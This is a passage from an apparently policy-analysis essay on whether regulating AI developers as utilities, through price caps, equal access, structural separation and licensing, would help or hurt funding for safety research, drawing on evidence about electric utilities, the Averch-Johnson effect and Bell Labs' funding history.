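The speed of change is another reason to doubt price control. Vipra and Korinek warn that rapid innovation keeps changing developers' costs, which makes a cap hard to set. Narechania and Sitaraman respond to broader concerns about speed by arguing that the industry's basic structure is fairly stable and that waiting gives companies time to entrench themselves. Bryson (2026), in *Are AI companies and digital platforms etc new utilities?*, similarly argues that new utilities are emerging at an accelerating rate, while governments have largely failed to recognise and regulate them since about 1980. Both sides may be right about different tools.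 Setting a sensible price cap requires a forecast of what a model will cost to run next year, but separating cloud companies from model developers does not.

### Objections to the utility model

State Senator Mallory McMorrow, one of El-Sayed's opponents in the primary, wanted more AI regulation but not utility-style regulation. Her spokesperson, Jackson Boaz, called Michigan's utility regulation "slow, often unaccountable, and somehow always more expensive". Her campaign preferred independent safety reviews of AI models, and Boaz compared AI rules to crash tests and seat belts.

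A campaign's complaint about one state is weak evidence that utility regulation raises costs, but the worry about speed is reasonable. US gas companies must give 180 days' notice when they seek advance approval for research costs. A safety team that discovered a new kind of deception in its models could not give that much notice. It could start work immediately, but the company might have to pay for the work out of profit.

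*Public Utility for What?*, a 2026 law article by Cohen, argues that utility regulation is good at making sure people can get a service on fair terms and suppliers earn an adequate return, but mostly leaves companies to decide how to design their systems and where to get their inputs. An electricity company might use coal, nuclear or solar power, with very different effects on everyone else. The United States therefore also relies on laws such as the Clean Air Act, which limits pollution from power plants, and on rules to protect critical infrastructure. Cohen thinks AI needs similar rules in addition to utility regulation.

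Her main concern is training data. She argues that false and antisocial outputs come partly from how online platforms collect and organise data, and she objects to treating misalignment as mainly a technical problem. She might therefore want developers to fund better datasets before they fund alignment research.

Her comparison with pollution rules still suggests a way to protect research budgets. If a law requires a power company to reduce its emissions, a price regulator will find it hard to reject the cost. Similarly, if a law required developers to show that their models met a safety standard, they would have a strong case for recovering the cost of the necessary research. Under utility regulation alone, that research would be optional, and regulators could more easily disallow its cost.

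### Price and profit control

Of these proposals, Vipra and Korinek's explains price control most clearly. They suggest that a regulator could cap a monopolist's prices or revenue, based on its costs or rate of return, or let the company set prices subject to approval. They expect problems with all of these options except perhaps the last. The regulator might not know the company's true costs, a generous return could encourage overinvestment, and political pressure for low prices could lead to underinvestment or worse quality.

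Proposals to regulate AI developers as utilities would combine economic regulation with standards for safety and reliability. None appears to say whether a price regulator should count safety research as a legitimate cost, or to set a minimum budget for it. Vipra and Korinek come closest, warning that competition may lead developers to invest less in safety research.

A profit limit directly reduces the income a developer can spend on research that the regulator has not approved. But a price limit has no effect if competition already keeps prices below it. OpenAI's revenue covered only 38% of its costs in 2025, so it would have needed to charge about 2.6 times as much to break even, assuming it lost no customers. Permission to charge that much would have been worth little while rivals charged less. Price control might therefore have little effect on such a developer's sales income for now,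 although the prospect of a future profit limit could still discourage its investors.

### Equal access

An equal-access duty would not directly limit a developer's total income, but it could stop the developer from charging some customers more than others. Suppose a bank would pay $10 million a year for a service, a hospital would pay $4 million, and each costs $3 million to serve. With separate prices, the developer has $8 million left for research and other costs. If it must charge both the same price, it does best by charging $10 million, which loses the hospital as a customer and leaves $7 million.

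The loss would be smaller if the law allowed different prices for different kinds of customer, as US utility law generally does. Public price lists might even increase a developer's income by discouraging the discounts that large customers now negotiate.

Requiring equal access to cloud computing would affect AI developers as buyers. Vipra and Korinek note that large technology companies can use their own computing power at less than the market price. If cloud companies had to offer outside developers the same terms as their own model teams, an independent developer could run more safety experiments for the same money. Google DeepMind, which belongs to a cloud company, might lose its price advantage.

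An equal-access duty could also make safety work more expensive or harder to do. A developer that had to accept almost every customer would need to spend more on detecting misuse, and might find it harder to release a model gradually. OpenAI gave companies including Duolingo, Stripe and Morgan Stanley early access to GPT-4, which Vipra and Korinek see as a possible threat to fair competition. But a limited release can help a developer find dangerous behaviour before millions of people use a model, so an equal-access law would need an exception for such releases.

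### Structural separation

Structural separation has a long history in utility law. The Hepburn Act of 1906 barred US railways from carrying most goods produced by companies they had a stake in, so that they could not favour their own freight. Narechania and Sitaraman like such rules because they are easy to enforce, as an inspector only has to check whether a company is in the forbidden business. For AI, they think separating cloud computing from models and applications would be the most useful step. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, which Sitaraman directs, has also published a plan by Asad Ramzanali that includes structural separation for cloud companies.

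AI Now Institute's *Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market* includes more sweeping options, such as barring chip designers from investing in AI developers and barring model developers from other AI markets. Vipra and Korinek see break-ups as a last resort. One of their options would stop investors in frontier developers from also investing in computing suppliers or in businesses such as search.

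Any of these rules could remove income that pays for safety research, even without setting prices. If Google had to give up Google DeepMind, the laboratory could no longer rely on money from search advertising or cloud computing, and would have to pay for research from its own sales or find new investors. Independent developers could lose money too. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, and Google's parent company has invested in Anthropic. A speaker in *Normal Policy Tools for a Normal Technology* adds that cloud companies have revenue-sharing and exclusivity agreements with AI companies. A strict separation rule could end these investments and agreements.

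Separating models from applications would have a similar effect. A developer might earn $1 billion a year from selling access to its models and $2 billion from its own applications, after all costs except safety research. Spending $500 million on that research would take one-sixth of this income. If the developer had to sell the application business, the same research would take half of the remaining income. It could recover some of the lost income by charging the new owner to use its models, and the sale would bring in cash. But future profits from the applications would go to a company with no duty to fund research on the models.

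Separation might improve safety in other ways. Vipra and Korinek suggest that investments by Microsoft and Google could weaken the commitment to safety at OpenAI and Anthropic. A developer without such investors might have less money but more freedom to spend it on safety.

One of Vipra and Korinek's options would bar companies that do certain kinds of AI research from using the results commercially. This option is especially risky for research budgets because a broad version would remove a developer's commercial reason to do alignment research that also improves products, such as work on reinforcement learning from human feedback.

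### Licences and limits on entry

By late 2026 several US politicians were proposing licences for AI companies. Representative Pramila Jayapal argues for a federal charter in The Capitol Forum's *AI Companies Should Need a Federal Charter to Operate* (2026). Her framework would license AI companies, separate AI from large technology platforms, and give unions and public-interest representatives seats on company boards, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026).

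Sanders and two House members are backing a stricter bill, the Ban Superintelligence Act. According to *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026), a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would issue permits for work on "advanced" AI and have complete access to developers' data centres. Wilkins mentions no price controls.

Traditional utility regulators often licensed a new supplier only if they thought the public needed one, whereas a safety regulator can license any number of companies, as long as their products or operations are safe. Until Congress deregulated US airlines in 1978, one federal agency controlled fares and routes while another certified aircraft as safe, and the safety certification continued after the price controls ended. Rediff's *Bharti Airtel Chairman Calls For Urgent AI Regulation Before Accidents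 Occur* (2026) reports that Sunil Mittal, chairman of the Indian telecoms company, has called for a global AI framework similar to aviation's. A government could adopt that model without setting any prices.

Limiting the entry of new competitors could protect the income that pays for safety research. If a new rival forced a developer with $10 billion of annual revenue to cut its prices by 5%, the developer would lose $500 million a year on the same sales. Keeping the rival out would preserve that money, but the developer could spend it on things other than safety research. Vipra and Korinek think that less competition could reduce the pressure to release models quickly and neglect safety research. They also warn that monopoly profits could pay for faster development of more powerful and dangerous models.

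Even a licence that covers only safety may limit entry, because the cost of getting one takes a larger share of a small company's revenue. A $50 million approval process would use 0.5% of a year's revenue at a developer that earns $10 billion and 50% at one that earns $100 million. When Anthropic and OpenAI asked for limits on AI competition in December 2026, Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) raised the possibility that they wanted to block new competitors. The article gives no evidence of this motive, but established developers could benefit from such rules whatever their motive.

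A licence that required models to pass safety tests before release would also give developers a reason to put the money they kept into safety research, much as a commitment to pause does. However, the incentive would favour research that helped models pass the tests, and might do little for exploratory work on dangers the tests did not cover.

Jayapal's framework combines a licence with structural separation, so its effects would differ between developers. The licence might leave Google DeepMind with fewer new competitors, but separation might end its parent company's financial support. Anthropic has no parent company, so it could gain more from the licence, provided the separation rule still let cloud companies invest in it.

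## US electric utilities: do permitted returns bias spending towards capital?

Vipra and Korinek warn that a generous permitted return could encourage overinvestment. Their warning reflects the Averch-Johnson effect, a theory published by the economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson in 1962. Economists have tested it mostly on US electric utilities, which have reported their spending to regulators for decades. If the theory is right, price regulation might lead AI developers to favour spending on computers and buildings over researchers.

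### Why capital looks cheap to a regulated company

In Averch and Johnson's model, a monopoly combines an amount of capital, K, with an amount of labor, L, and earns revenue R(K,L) from what it produces. Each unit of labor costs w. Each dollar of capital costs r a year, the return that investors could get elsewhere at similar risk. The company chooses K and L to

maximise R(K,L) − wL − rK

The regulator limits what the company may keep after paying for labor to a permitted return, s, on its capital:

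R(K,L) − wL ≤ sK

If the company could earn more than s without the regulator's limit, the limit binds, so R − wL equals sK and profit equals (s − r)K. With s and r fixed, the company can increase its profit only by adding capital.

To find the mix of capital and labor it will choose, economists combine the profit and the limit into one expression:

R − wL − rK − λ(R − wL − sK)

Here λ measures how tightly the limit holds the company back, and it lies between 0 and 1. At the company's best choice, a small change in labor or capital leaves this expression unchanged. For labor, this means that R_L = w, where R_L is the revenue from one more unit of labor. The company therefore hires people until the last one brings in just what they cost, as an unregulated company would. For capital, the condition is (1 − λ)R_K = r − λs, which rearranges to

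R_K = r − [λ/(1 − λ)] × (s − r)

Because s is greater than r, the right-hand side is less than r. The company keeps adding capital after the extra revenue has fallen below the capital's true cost. If Q_K and Q_L are the extra output from one more unit of capital and of labor, dividing the capital condition by the labor condition gives

Q_K / Q_L = R_K / R_L < r / w

A company that produced its output at the lowest cost would make the two ratios equal. The regulated company uses more capital and less labor to produce the same output. *When Does Regulation Distort Costs?* (Cicala, 2014) derives the same condition for power plants, with fuel in place of labor.

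Suppose a utility can get a job done either by staff who cost $6.5 million a year or by a $100 million machine that never wears out. If capital costs 7% a year, the machine costs $7 million a year, so the staff are $500,000 cheaper. But with a permitted return of 8%, customers would pay $8 million a year for the machine, and shareholders would gain the extra $1 million. Shareholders would gain nothing from the staff, whose cost passes to customers without a markup, so the company prefers the machine despite its higher cost.

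The model also predicts that lowering the permitted return, s, makes the company use more capital, as long as s stays above the cost of capital, r. Suppose a monopoly with K billion dollars of capital has 0.14K − 0.01K² billion dollars a year left after paying for labor, and capital costs 7% a year.

| Permitted return | Capital the company chooses | Profit above the cost of capital | Capital cost implied by its choice |
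|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | $3.5 billion | $122.5 million | 7% |
| 9% | $5 billion | $100 million | 4% |
| 8% | $6 billion | $60 million | 2% |

Without a limit, this company would earn 10.5% on its capital. When the regulator allows only 9%, the company can still collect much of what customers are willing to pay, but it needs a larger rate base to justify the income. At 8% it needs an even larger one. Some of the extra capital is useful, because an unregulated monopoly produces too little. The waste comes from using capital for jobs that labor could do more cheaply.

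These results depend on the permitted return exceeding the cost of capital. If the two are equal, a larger rate base earns shareholders nothing extra, and if the permitted return is lower, every additional dollar of capital loses them money. The limit must also bind, because a company whose competitors already hold its return below the permitted level gains nothing from a larger rate base. Finally, the model assumes that the regulator reviews the company continuously and adjusts prices whenever its return moves away from the permitted level.

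### Early tests

Several economists looked for the effect in the 1970s. Petersen's *An Empirical Test of Regulatory Effects* (1975) used data on costs, input prices and output in electric power production to compare companies under three measures of how regulators set permitted returns. As the model predicts, companies with lower permitted returns had higher costs and spent a larger share of them on capital.

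*A Test of Two Views of the Regulatory Mechanism* (Israilevich and Kowalewski, 1987) lists Courville, Spann and Cowing among those who found that electric utilities used too much capital. But an early version of *Emissions Trading, Electricity Industry Restructuring, and Investment in Pollution Abatement* (Fowlie, 2005) cites a study by Boyes that found no support for this effect.

Dunkle Werner and Jarvis explain why many economists consider the older evidence weak. Most studies compared different companies or states at one time, used data on single plants rather than whole companies, or had small samples. Comparisons between companies can mislead. For example, a utility that serves a city with underground cables will own more capital per worker than one that strings wires across farmland, whatever return its regulator permits.

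If Petersen was right, stricter regulators could make the problem worse. *Disallowances and overcapitalization in the U.S. electric utility industry* reaches a similar conclusion from a theoretical model. In the model, disallowances on capital spending can lower a utility's return, which in some cases increases its incentive to use too much capital. So a regulator that disallowed part of an AI developer's spending on computers could not assume that the developer would buy fewer of them.

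### Joskow's objection

In 1974 the economist Paul Joskow challenged the assumption that regulators review utilities continuously. As Israilevich and Kowalewski recount, Joskow thought that regulators mainly wanted to avoid conflict, and that customers complained much more about rising prices than about high profits. If a utility could raise its profit without raising its prices, regulators usually let it keep the money. Most reviews began because a utility asked for higher prices.

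On this view, the bias should depend on whether costs are rising or falling. When costs are falling, a utility does not need to ask for a price increase and can keep whatever it saves, so it has good reason to choose the cheapest mix of capital and labor. When costs are rising, it has to return to the regulator repeatedly and its profit depends more closely on its rate base, so the Averch-Johnson model describes its position better.

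Israilevich and Kowalewski tested this on the seven major electric utilities in Ohio between 1965 and 1982. From 1965 to 1968, average costs fell and the utilities rarely asked for rate hearings. After 1975, costs rose quickly and hearings became frequent. The economists estimated that regulation, by distorting the utilities' choice of capital, labor and fuel, raised their costs by an average of about 67% from 1965 to 1973 and about 83% from 1974 to 1982. This increase fits Joskow's argument better than a model in which the regulator behaves the same way every year.

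However, estimates this large are hard to believe. Atkinson and Halvorsen had earlier used data from 1970 and estimated an excess of only 9%. Israilevich and Kowalewski think their own figures are higher because they include the effects of regulation on technical progress over time. But their sample covered one state, and the second period included the oil shocks of the 1970s. Their method also combined the effects of all regulation, including pollution rules and automatic adjustments for fuel costs, so it cannot isolate the effect of the permitted return.

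Israilevich and Kowalewski's results on technical progress are more relevant to research. They estimated that regulation slowed it by about 0.64 percentage points a year in the first period and 0.44 in the second. This contradicts Joskow, who expected regulation to do more damage when hearings were frequent. They treat these figures as a guide to the direction of the bias, and they did not measure research spending. Still, the estimates suggest that a regulator could approve every cost in a rate case and miss a loss of innovation, because regulators in a rate case mainly examine how efficiently a company runs its existing equipment.

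### Forty years of rate cases

Dunkle Werner and Jarvis had much better data. They used a database of all significant rate cases for US investor-owned electricity and gas utilities from 1980 to 2022, including more than 3,500 decisions on the return to shareholders. They combined it with the financial reports that electric utilities file with the federal government.

Their first task was to estimate how much shareholders really required. Lenders agree an interest rate, but nobody can observe the return that shareholders need. Regulators often estimate it with the capital asset pricing model, which starts with the return on a safe investment and adds a premium for risk:

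required return on equity = safe return + (β × extra return on the whole stock market)

A company's β measures how strongly its shares move with the market. With a safe return of 4%, an extra market return of 5% and a β of 0.6, shareholders would require a 7% return. If the regulator approved 10%, the gap would be 3 percentage points.

Small changes in these assumptions greatly affect the estimated gap. In Dunkle Werner and Jarvis's central version, it has generally been 2 to 5 percentage points over the past three decades. With assumptions more favourable to the utilities, it was 0.5 to 2 points. UK regulators have approved returns up to 4 points lower than US regulators have, and UK utilities have still attracted investment, although the two countries' utilities differ in many ways.

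Dunkle Werner and Jarvis also found evidence that utilities time rate cases to their advantage. Permitted returns rose fairly quickly when interest rates rose but fell more slowly when they fell, and each extra year between rate cases was associated with a gap about 0.14 points larger. Regulators rounded the return to whole numbers surprisingly often, even though a fraction of a point can cost customers millions of dollars.

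To test for a bias towards capital, they followed each utility in each state from one rate case to the next. They compared changes in the gap with changes in the utility's assets, after removing changes common to all utilities in the same month. Comparing each utility with itself avoids the problem with cables and farmland. When the gap grew by one percentage point, capital assets rose by about 3–4%. For a utility with $10 billion of assets, that is roughly $300–400 million more.

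The estimated change in total operating costs was slightly negative, but too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Some smaller categories increased, including the cost of running local distribution networks, which rose by nearly 5%. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis suggest that new equipment may need more people to operate and maintain it. More capital spending may therefore lead to more spending on some salaries, but this would help only researchers who work with the new equipment.

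The study cannot rule out other explanations. A regulator that wants more construction, perhaps to create local jobs, might approve a higher return to encourage it. The data also do not show whether a utility built new assets or took over existing ones. A takeover would increase the utility's capital without adding any to the state's electricity system.

Dunkle Werner and Jarvis associate higher permitted returns with more capital, and present this as new potential evidence for the Averch-Johnson effect. Petersen, however, associated lower permitted returns with a larger share of capital. The original model predicts Petersen's result because the company in it expands as far as customers' willingness to pay allows. A real utility may have to stop much earlier, because state commissions must approve all major investments, as Cicala notes, or because it runs out of projects it can justify. A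 higher return then gives it more reason to propose the next project. Both results suggest that the permitted return affects investment, but a regulator would draw opposite conclusions from them about whether to raise or lower it.

Dunkle Werner and Jarvis estimate that excess returns cost US customers an average of $7.2 billion a year over the past three decades, in 2019 prices, with a range of $3.1 billion to $10.6 billion. Customers would have paid $6.2 billion of this even if utilities had added no capital in response. Most of the cost is thus a transfer from customers to shareholders, and the investment distortion accounts for only about $1 billion, or one-seventh of the total, which Dunkle Werner and Jarvis call a largely second-order effect.

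A regulator that overpaid an AI developer's investors by a few percentage points would probably do the same. The developer could spend some of the extra profit on safety research, but the formula would not require it to, and its investors would have a claim on the money.

### Scrubbers, catalysts and cheaper coal

Pollution control is a closer analogue to safety research than wires or power stations, because it protects people outside the company and usually brings in no extra revenue. Coal plants can choose between capital-heavy and cheaper ways to control pollution. Some US states ended cost-of-service regulation of power plants in the 1990s and around 2000 while others kept it, so economists could compare the choices that similar plants made under the two systems.

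Fowlie studied a programme to cut nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog, in 19 eastern states. Each plant needed permits for its emissions. Its operator could buy more permits, make modest changes to the boilers, or install a catalytic system that removed up to 90% of the pollution. Major equipment could cost more than $50 million for one generating unit. Twelve of the states had passed laws to restructure their electricity industries by 1999, and the other seven decided not to.

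The 2005 version of the study covered 702 coal-fired units, 326 of which Fowlie classed as regulated, and reported results for 588. Fowlie used software from an industry research institute to estimate what each type of control would cost at each unit, and inferred from managers' choices how much weight they gave to up-front and running costs. Among plants of the same age, managers in restructured markets were more reluctant to choose options with high capital costs. A larger share of the capacity in regulated markets received the catalytic systems, even though average estimated costs were very similar in the two groups.

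The final version, Fowlie's *Emissions Trading, Electricity Restructuring, and Investment in Pollution Abatement* (2010), confirmed that deregulated plants were less likely to adopt the more capital-intensive options. As a result, a larger share of the permitted pollution came from states where air quality problems tended to be worse. The early version cites an estimate that moving 11 tons of daily emissions from North Carolina to Maryland for ten days could cause about one death. The most capital-intensive control cut an average unit's emissions by about 12 tons a day.

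The Averch-Johnson effect is only one possible reason for this difference. Regulated utilities could expect customers to pay for the equipment, while deregulated plants had to recover the cost from uncertain market prices. Many deregulated companies also had poor credit ratings, which would have made it harder to borrow. A permitted return reduced regulated plants' risk, so it could have encouraged them to invest more even if it only equalled the cost of capital.

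Cicala examined sulfur dioxide, which causes acid rain. A plant could switch to low-sulfur coal, buy pollution allowances, or install a scrubber, a large machine that removes sulfur from exhaust gases. A scrubber cost around $400 per kilowatt of capacity, compared with $1,000 to $1,500 for an entire coal plant. Cicala compared units at plants that utilities had sold or transferred out of regulation with units at up to ten plants that had not changed status. The plants in each comparison had burned the same type of coal and were no more than 200 miles apart. The sample had 384 units, 197 of them deregulated, and none had a scrubber at the start.

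After deregulation, units were 7.2 percentage points less likely to have a scrubber and 10 points more likely to have switched to low-sulfur coal. Only three of the roughly 200 deregulated units installed a scrubber in the first six years. The share of units that did neither was not significantly different between deregulated and regulated units. Many deregulated plants therefore switched to low-sulfur coal, which needed less capital than a scrubber, and there is no clear sign that deregulation led plants to give up on controlling sulfur.

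This pattern fits the Averch-Johnson model, but local politics could also have produced it. Mines that sold high-sulfur coal wanted nearby plants to install scrubbers and keep buying from them, and they may have influenced state regulators. Cicala cannot separate this influence from capital bias among the plants that switched coal. Studies of earlier choices under the same sulfur programme, which Fowlie summarises, had mixed results, with some finding little or no sign that regulation favoured scrubbers.

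Another of Cicala's findings, that deregulated plants paid 12% less for coal, has not held up well. Han, Houde and colleagues (2021), in a comment on *When Does Regulation Distort Costs?*, found that a few unusual plants strongly influenced this estimate. With methods less sensitive to such plants, the effect was less than half as large and not statistically different from zero. The comment does not test the finding on scrubbers, but it is a reason for caution about how much deregulation improved efficiency.

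Cheaper methods are not necessarily worse for outsiders. Grinstein and Larkin (2021) also studied electric utilities after restructuring and concluded that incentives to cut costs can be environmentally friendly. An AI developer under pressure to save money might likewise find a cheaper way to test its models, so lower spending would not prove that it had become less careful.

The analogy has an important limit because federal programmes capped total emissions, so power companies had to pay for cleaner production or for permits whether or not they were regulated utilities. The studies therefore show how price regulation affects the way a company complies when the law already requires it to act. They provide much less evidence on whether price regulation alone would make a company do more to protect outsiders.

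### Research staff, rented computing and gold-plating

Safety research made up mostly of salaries and rented computing would earn shareholders no return, even if customers covered its full cost. The Averch-Johnson model therefore predicts that a developer would try to do the same research with more of its own equipment. It might buy computers instead of renting them, or replace some of its researchers' work with automated tests on machines it owned. This would be harmless if the tests were just as good, but a team looking for new kinds of dangerous behaviour may need experienced people more than it needs more computers.

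The prediction could easily fail for a frontier AI developer. Its investors take large risks and may require a much higher return than a regulator used to electric utilities would approve. If so, owning equipment would lose them money, and the developer would have a reason to rent more computing power instead. If competition already kept the developer's profits below the permitted level, the rule would favour neither owning nor renting.

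Even where the bias exists, more capital does not necessarily mean more research. Gold-plating means spending more than a service needs because customers must pay for it. A developer might gold-plate a testing centre with more security, spare capacity and office space than its researchers could use. Its reported safety spending would rise, but it might not run any more experiments. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis found that a one-point increase in the gap was associated with about 3% more spending on a group of assets that included office buildings, trucks and computer equipment. Their data cannot show how much of this was waste, but an outsider would find it hard to judge whether such assets were needed.

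A regulator could reduce this risk by looking at the research itself, including how many people work on it, how much computing power they use and which questions they study. It would still have to distinguish useful facilities from wasteful ones, since a secure laboratory for testing dangerous models might be expensive but necessary. The evidence from pollution controls suggests that companies are more willing to make such investments when they expect customers to pay.

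Salaries and rented computing have a further disadvantage if Joskow was right that regulators care most about rising prices. Customers pay for operating costs at once but for equipment over several years, so a regulator trying to hold down this year's bills would save more by cutting spending on researchers than on machines, and shareholders would have little reason to object.

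## Bell Labs: research paid for by telephone customers

The history of Bell Labs is the best evidence against the worry that regulators who care mainly about this year's bills would cut researchers' salaries. Bell Labs was the research arm of the Bell System, a group of companies under American Telephone and Telegraph (AT&T) that ran most of the US telephone network until 1984. For almost six decades, telephone customers helped pay its scientists through their monthly bills, and its inventions included the transistor and the solar cell.

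The protected research was only part of what Bell Labs did. In 1982 it had a budget of $2 billion and 25,000 employees, according to *Effects of Deregulation and Divestiture on Research*, which the Office of Technology Assessment wrote for the US Congress about a year after AT&T's break-up. Most of the employees developed products for AT&T to sell or use, and about 10% of the budget went to scientific research.

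### How the money reached Bell Labs

The California Public Utilities Commission's *Decision No. 90362* (1979) describes the arrangement in detail. AT&T wholly owned 19 of the 23 local telephone companies in the Bell System and had large stakes in the others, including about 90% of Pacific Telephone in California. Each local company paid AT&T a fee under a "licence contract", which took roughly its final form in 1918. In return, AT&T promised advice, services and continuous fundamental research. The local company recorded the fee as an operating expense, and state regulators let it recover most of the cost through telephone rates.

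AT&T used part of the fee to pay Bell Labs for fundamental research and systems engineering, which included planning how the parts of the network should work together. Western Electric, AT&T's manufacturing company, paid Bell Labs separately to design and develop specific products, and could recover this cost through its equipment prices. The local companies bought nearly all their equipment from Western Electric, so telephone customers ultimately paid for much of this work too.

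According to Bolter, McConnaughey and colleagues, Western Electric provided 60% of Bell Labs' research budget in 1979, for design and development, and the other 40% paid for fundamental research and systems engineering. In 1982 the local companies contributed $464.5 million to this research and engineering, about 23% of Bell Labs' $2 billion budget. AT&T's long-distance division also contributed, which may explain part of the gap between 23% and 40%. The local companies had about 87 million telephone lines in 1983, so their contribution cost roughly $5.35 per line a year, or 45 cents a month.

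Until October 1974, AT&T charged each local company a fee of 1% of its adjusted revenue. It then began to charge its estimated cost of providing the services, plus a return on the capital it used for them. This change reduced what AT&T's shareholders could gain from cuts to research. Suppose the local companies had adjusted revenue of $10 billion and paid $100 million under the 1% fee, while the services cost AT&T $120 million. Shareholders would cover the $20 million shortfall, and a $20 million cut to research would save them that amount. Under the later formula, the fee would cover the whole $120 million, and the same cut would reduce the fee by $20 million. Shareholders would gain from the lower fee only until regulators next reset telephone rates.

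In 1975, the first full year under the new formula, Pacific's payment rose 57%, from $29.6 million to $46.7 million. AT&T's shareholders may previously have paid for some of the work, or AT&T may have started assigning more costs to the contract. By 1977 the payment had reached $69.4 million, about 2% of Pacific's operating expenses.

### How regulators challenged the fee

California's regulators had long refused to let Pacific recover the whole fee. They deducted about 6% for costs that clearly served investors and another 7% for investor costs they could not identify. Together, the deductions would have come to nearly $8 million of the $59.3 million payment in 1976. Both were rough estimates, so two accountants on the commission's staff spent about two years studying where the money went.

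The accountant who examined Bell Labs wanted to disallow any research that was a necessary part of developing products. He argued that this research was on a continuum with work Western Electric already paid for, and that it did not benefit the local companies until it produced a new or better product. He defined product development so broadly that it included new ways of using existing equipment, because he thought these would require new products. Pacific replied that customers should pay for any work whose primary purpose was to benefit the local companies.

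The commission rejected both versions and asked instead whether each expense was "of direct and primary benefit to the ratepayers" of the local company. Customers should normally pay for expenses that met this test, even if the work also helped Western Electric develop products. If the company could not show such a benefit, customers should not pay, even if they gained indirectly. The commission counted a modern, reliable network as a benefit to customers, but not the development of equipment that Western Electric would sell in competition with other manufacturers.

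A similar test would cause problems for AI safety research. Work that stopped a model from leaking customers' data would probably pass, but work that stopped strangers from using the model to build weapons might fail, because it mainly protects people who are not customers. California's test would not have helped much, because it let the commission reject a useful expense for serious reasons of public policy but had no matching exception to allow research that mainly benefited the public. AI developers would also recognize the accountant's continuum, since their alignment research often improves their products.

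A disallowance did not stop the research. The commission accepted that it could not order Pacific to stop paying AT&T, except perhaps in a financial emergency. It could only disallow the cost, and AT&T, as Pacific's main owner, would then bear most of the loss. AT&T also collected fees from local companies in many other states, so no single state could remove much of Bell Labs' income. A national regulator of AI developers, by contrast, could put a whole research budget at risk with one decision.

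The regulators also struggled to judge research they did not fully understand. Pacific complained that the accountant was neither a scientist nor an engineer. He had examined 85 confidential research authorisations, and the parties argued for months about who else could see them. The licence contract took almost as much of the commission's time as the rest of the rate case.

Federal regulators had similar difficulties. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulated interstate calls, finished a long review of AT&T's costs in 1977. In *Statement by Commissioner Abbott Washburn on Docket 19129*, Washburn (1977) complained that the record was "overblown" on some tangential matters and inadequate on more important ones. An AI regulator would probably find safety research even harder to examine, since a full account of how a model can be misused could be dangerous to share.

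### Why competition made cost allocation stricter

While AT&T controlled nearly the whole industry, customers paid for research through either the licence fee or the price of Western Electric's equipment, so it made little difference to them which Bell company funded it. Once other manufacturers could sell equipment, the choice of which company funded research affected whether Western Electric or a competitor won a sale.

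Suppose Western Electric spends $10 million developing an office switchboard and sells 10,000 of them. It has to add $1,000 to the price of each to recover the cost. If telephone customers pay for the development through the licence fee instead, Western Electric can charge $1,000 less than an equally efficient rival. Utility law usually treats this kind of cross-subsidy as an abuse.

Trebing's *A Critique of Structure Regulation in Common Carrier Telecommunications* traces how competition arrived. In 1959 the FCC let private users build microwave links for their own communications. Its 1968 Carterfone decision allowed customers to attach other companies' equipment to the network. In 1969 the FCC authorised a new company, MCI, to offer private lines between St. Louis and Chicago, and in 1971 it opened the private-line market more generally.

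These decisions created companies with a commercial reason to question AT&T's accounts. In the California case, a group of independent equipment suppliers and a company called Compath supported the accountant's attempt to remove product research from the fee. The commission insisted that its job was to set fair telephone rates and that it could not control Western Electric's prices. But it refused to let customers fund products that would compete with those suppliers.

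In 1980, the FCC went beyond checking how AT&T divided its costs and required it to separate its businesses. The Computer II decision freed telephone equipment and more advanced communication services from price control, but AT&T had to sell them through a separate subsidiary. The rest of the company had to deal with that subsidiary at arm's length.

Frontier AI developers already compete, so a regulator would face disputes over research costs from the start. Rivals would have good reason to object if one developer could charge research to captive customers or customers paying regulated prices, especially if the research also made that developer's products more attractive.

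### Research after the break-up

The US Department of Justice sued AT&T in 1974 for using its control of local networks to exclude competitors. Under the settlement, AT&T gave up its local companies on 1 January 1984 but kept Western Electric, Bell Labs and the long-distance network. The local companies stopped paying the licence fee and formed seven regional groups, which jointly funded a new laboratory called Bellcore. A significant part of Bell Labs' research moved there.

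The Office of Technology Assessment expected AT&T to keep doing basic research in fields such as computer science and solid-state physics, where the company now hoped to sell products. But the office warned that competition could tempt AT&T to move money into short-term projects, and that any change might take years to show.

At first, research spending grew. *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) quotes a 1989 magazine report that AT&T's yearly research and development budget had risen from about $2 billion at the break-up to about $2.7 billion in 1988. Basic research still received about 10% of Bell Labs' budget. The president of Bell Labs estimated that its ideas were becoming products about 30% faster.

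The US National Research Council's 2006 report *Renewing U.S. Telecommunications Research* gives longer-run figures for Bell Labs and the other laboratories that came out of the Bell System.

| Year | Researchers at Bell System companies and their successors | Research and development spending |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | about 1,000 | not given |
| 1981 | 1,200 | $3.2 billion |
| 1997 | about 1,920 | not given |
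| 2001 | 1,570 | $6.0 billion |

Consumer prices nearly doubled between 1981 and 2001, so spending hardly changed after inflation. The number of researchers was still higher in 2001 than before the break-up. The end of the licence fee therefore did not cause an immediate collapse, and the number of researchers did not fall until more than a decade later.

The National Research Council is more concerned about the kind of research these people did, and concludes that the industry moved from long-term to short-term work and reduced its support for fundamental research. Staff counts don't show this shift, because a physicist who moves from a ten-year problem to next year's product is still counted as a researcher. The change had several causes. AT&T still had telephone revenue to spend on research after 1984, but it expected lower prices and a smaller share of the market. The regional companies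 had agreed to fund Bellcore for only about five to seven years. They later sold it, and it had to find other customers and radically change its research programme.

AT&T decided in 1995 to split again. Most of Bell Labs went to Lucent Technologies, a new equipment company, while about a quarter of its research staff formed AT&T Labs. Lucent continued to give Bell Labs about 1% of its revenue, which the National Research Council suggests might be best practice for a large equipment maker, but the research budget fell as Lucent shrank. The old licence fee had also been 1% of revenue for decades, and it had grown because the monopoly paying it was expanding. If an AI developer promised a fixed percentage of revenue for safety research, the budget could fall just when competition made it most tempting to take risks.

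### What the monopoly held back

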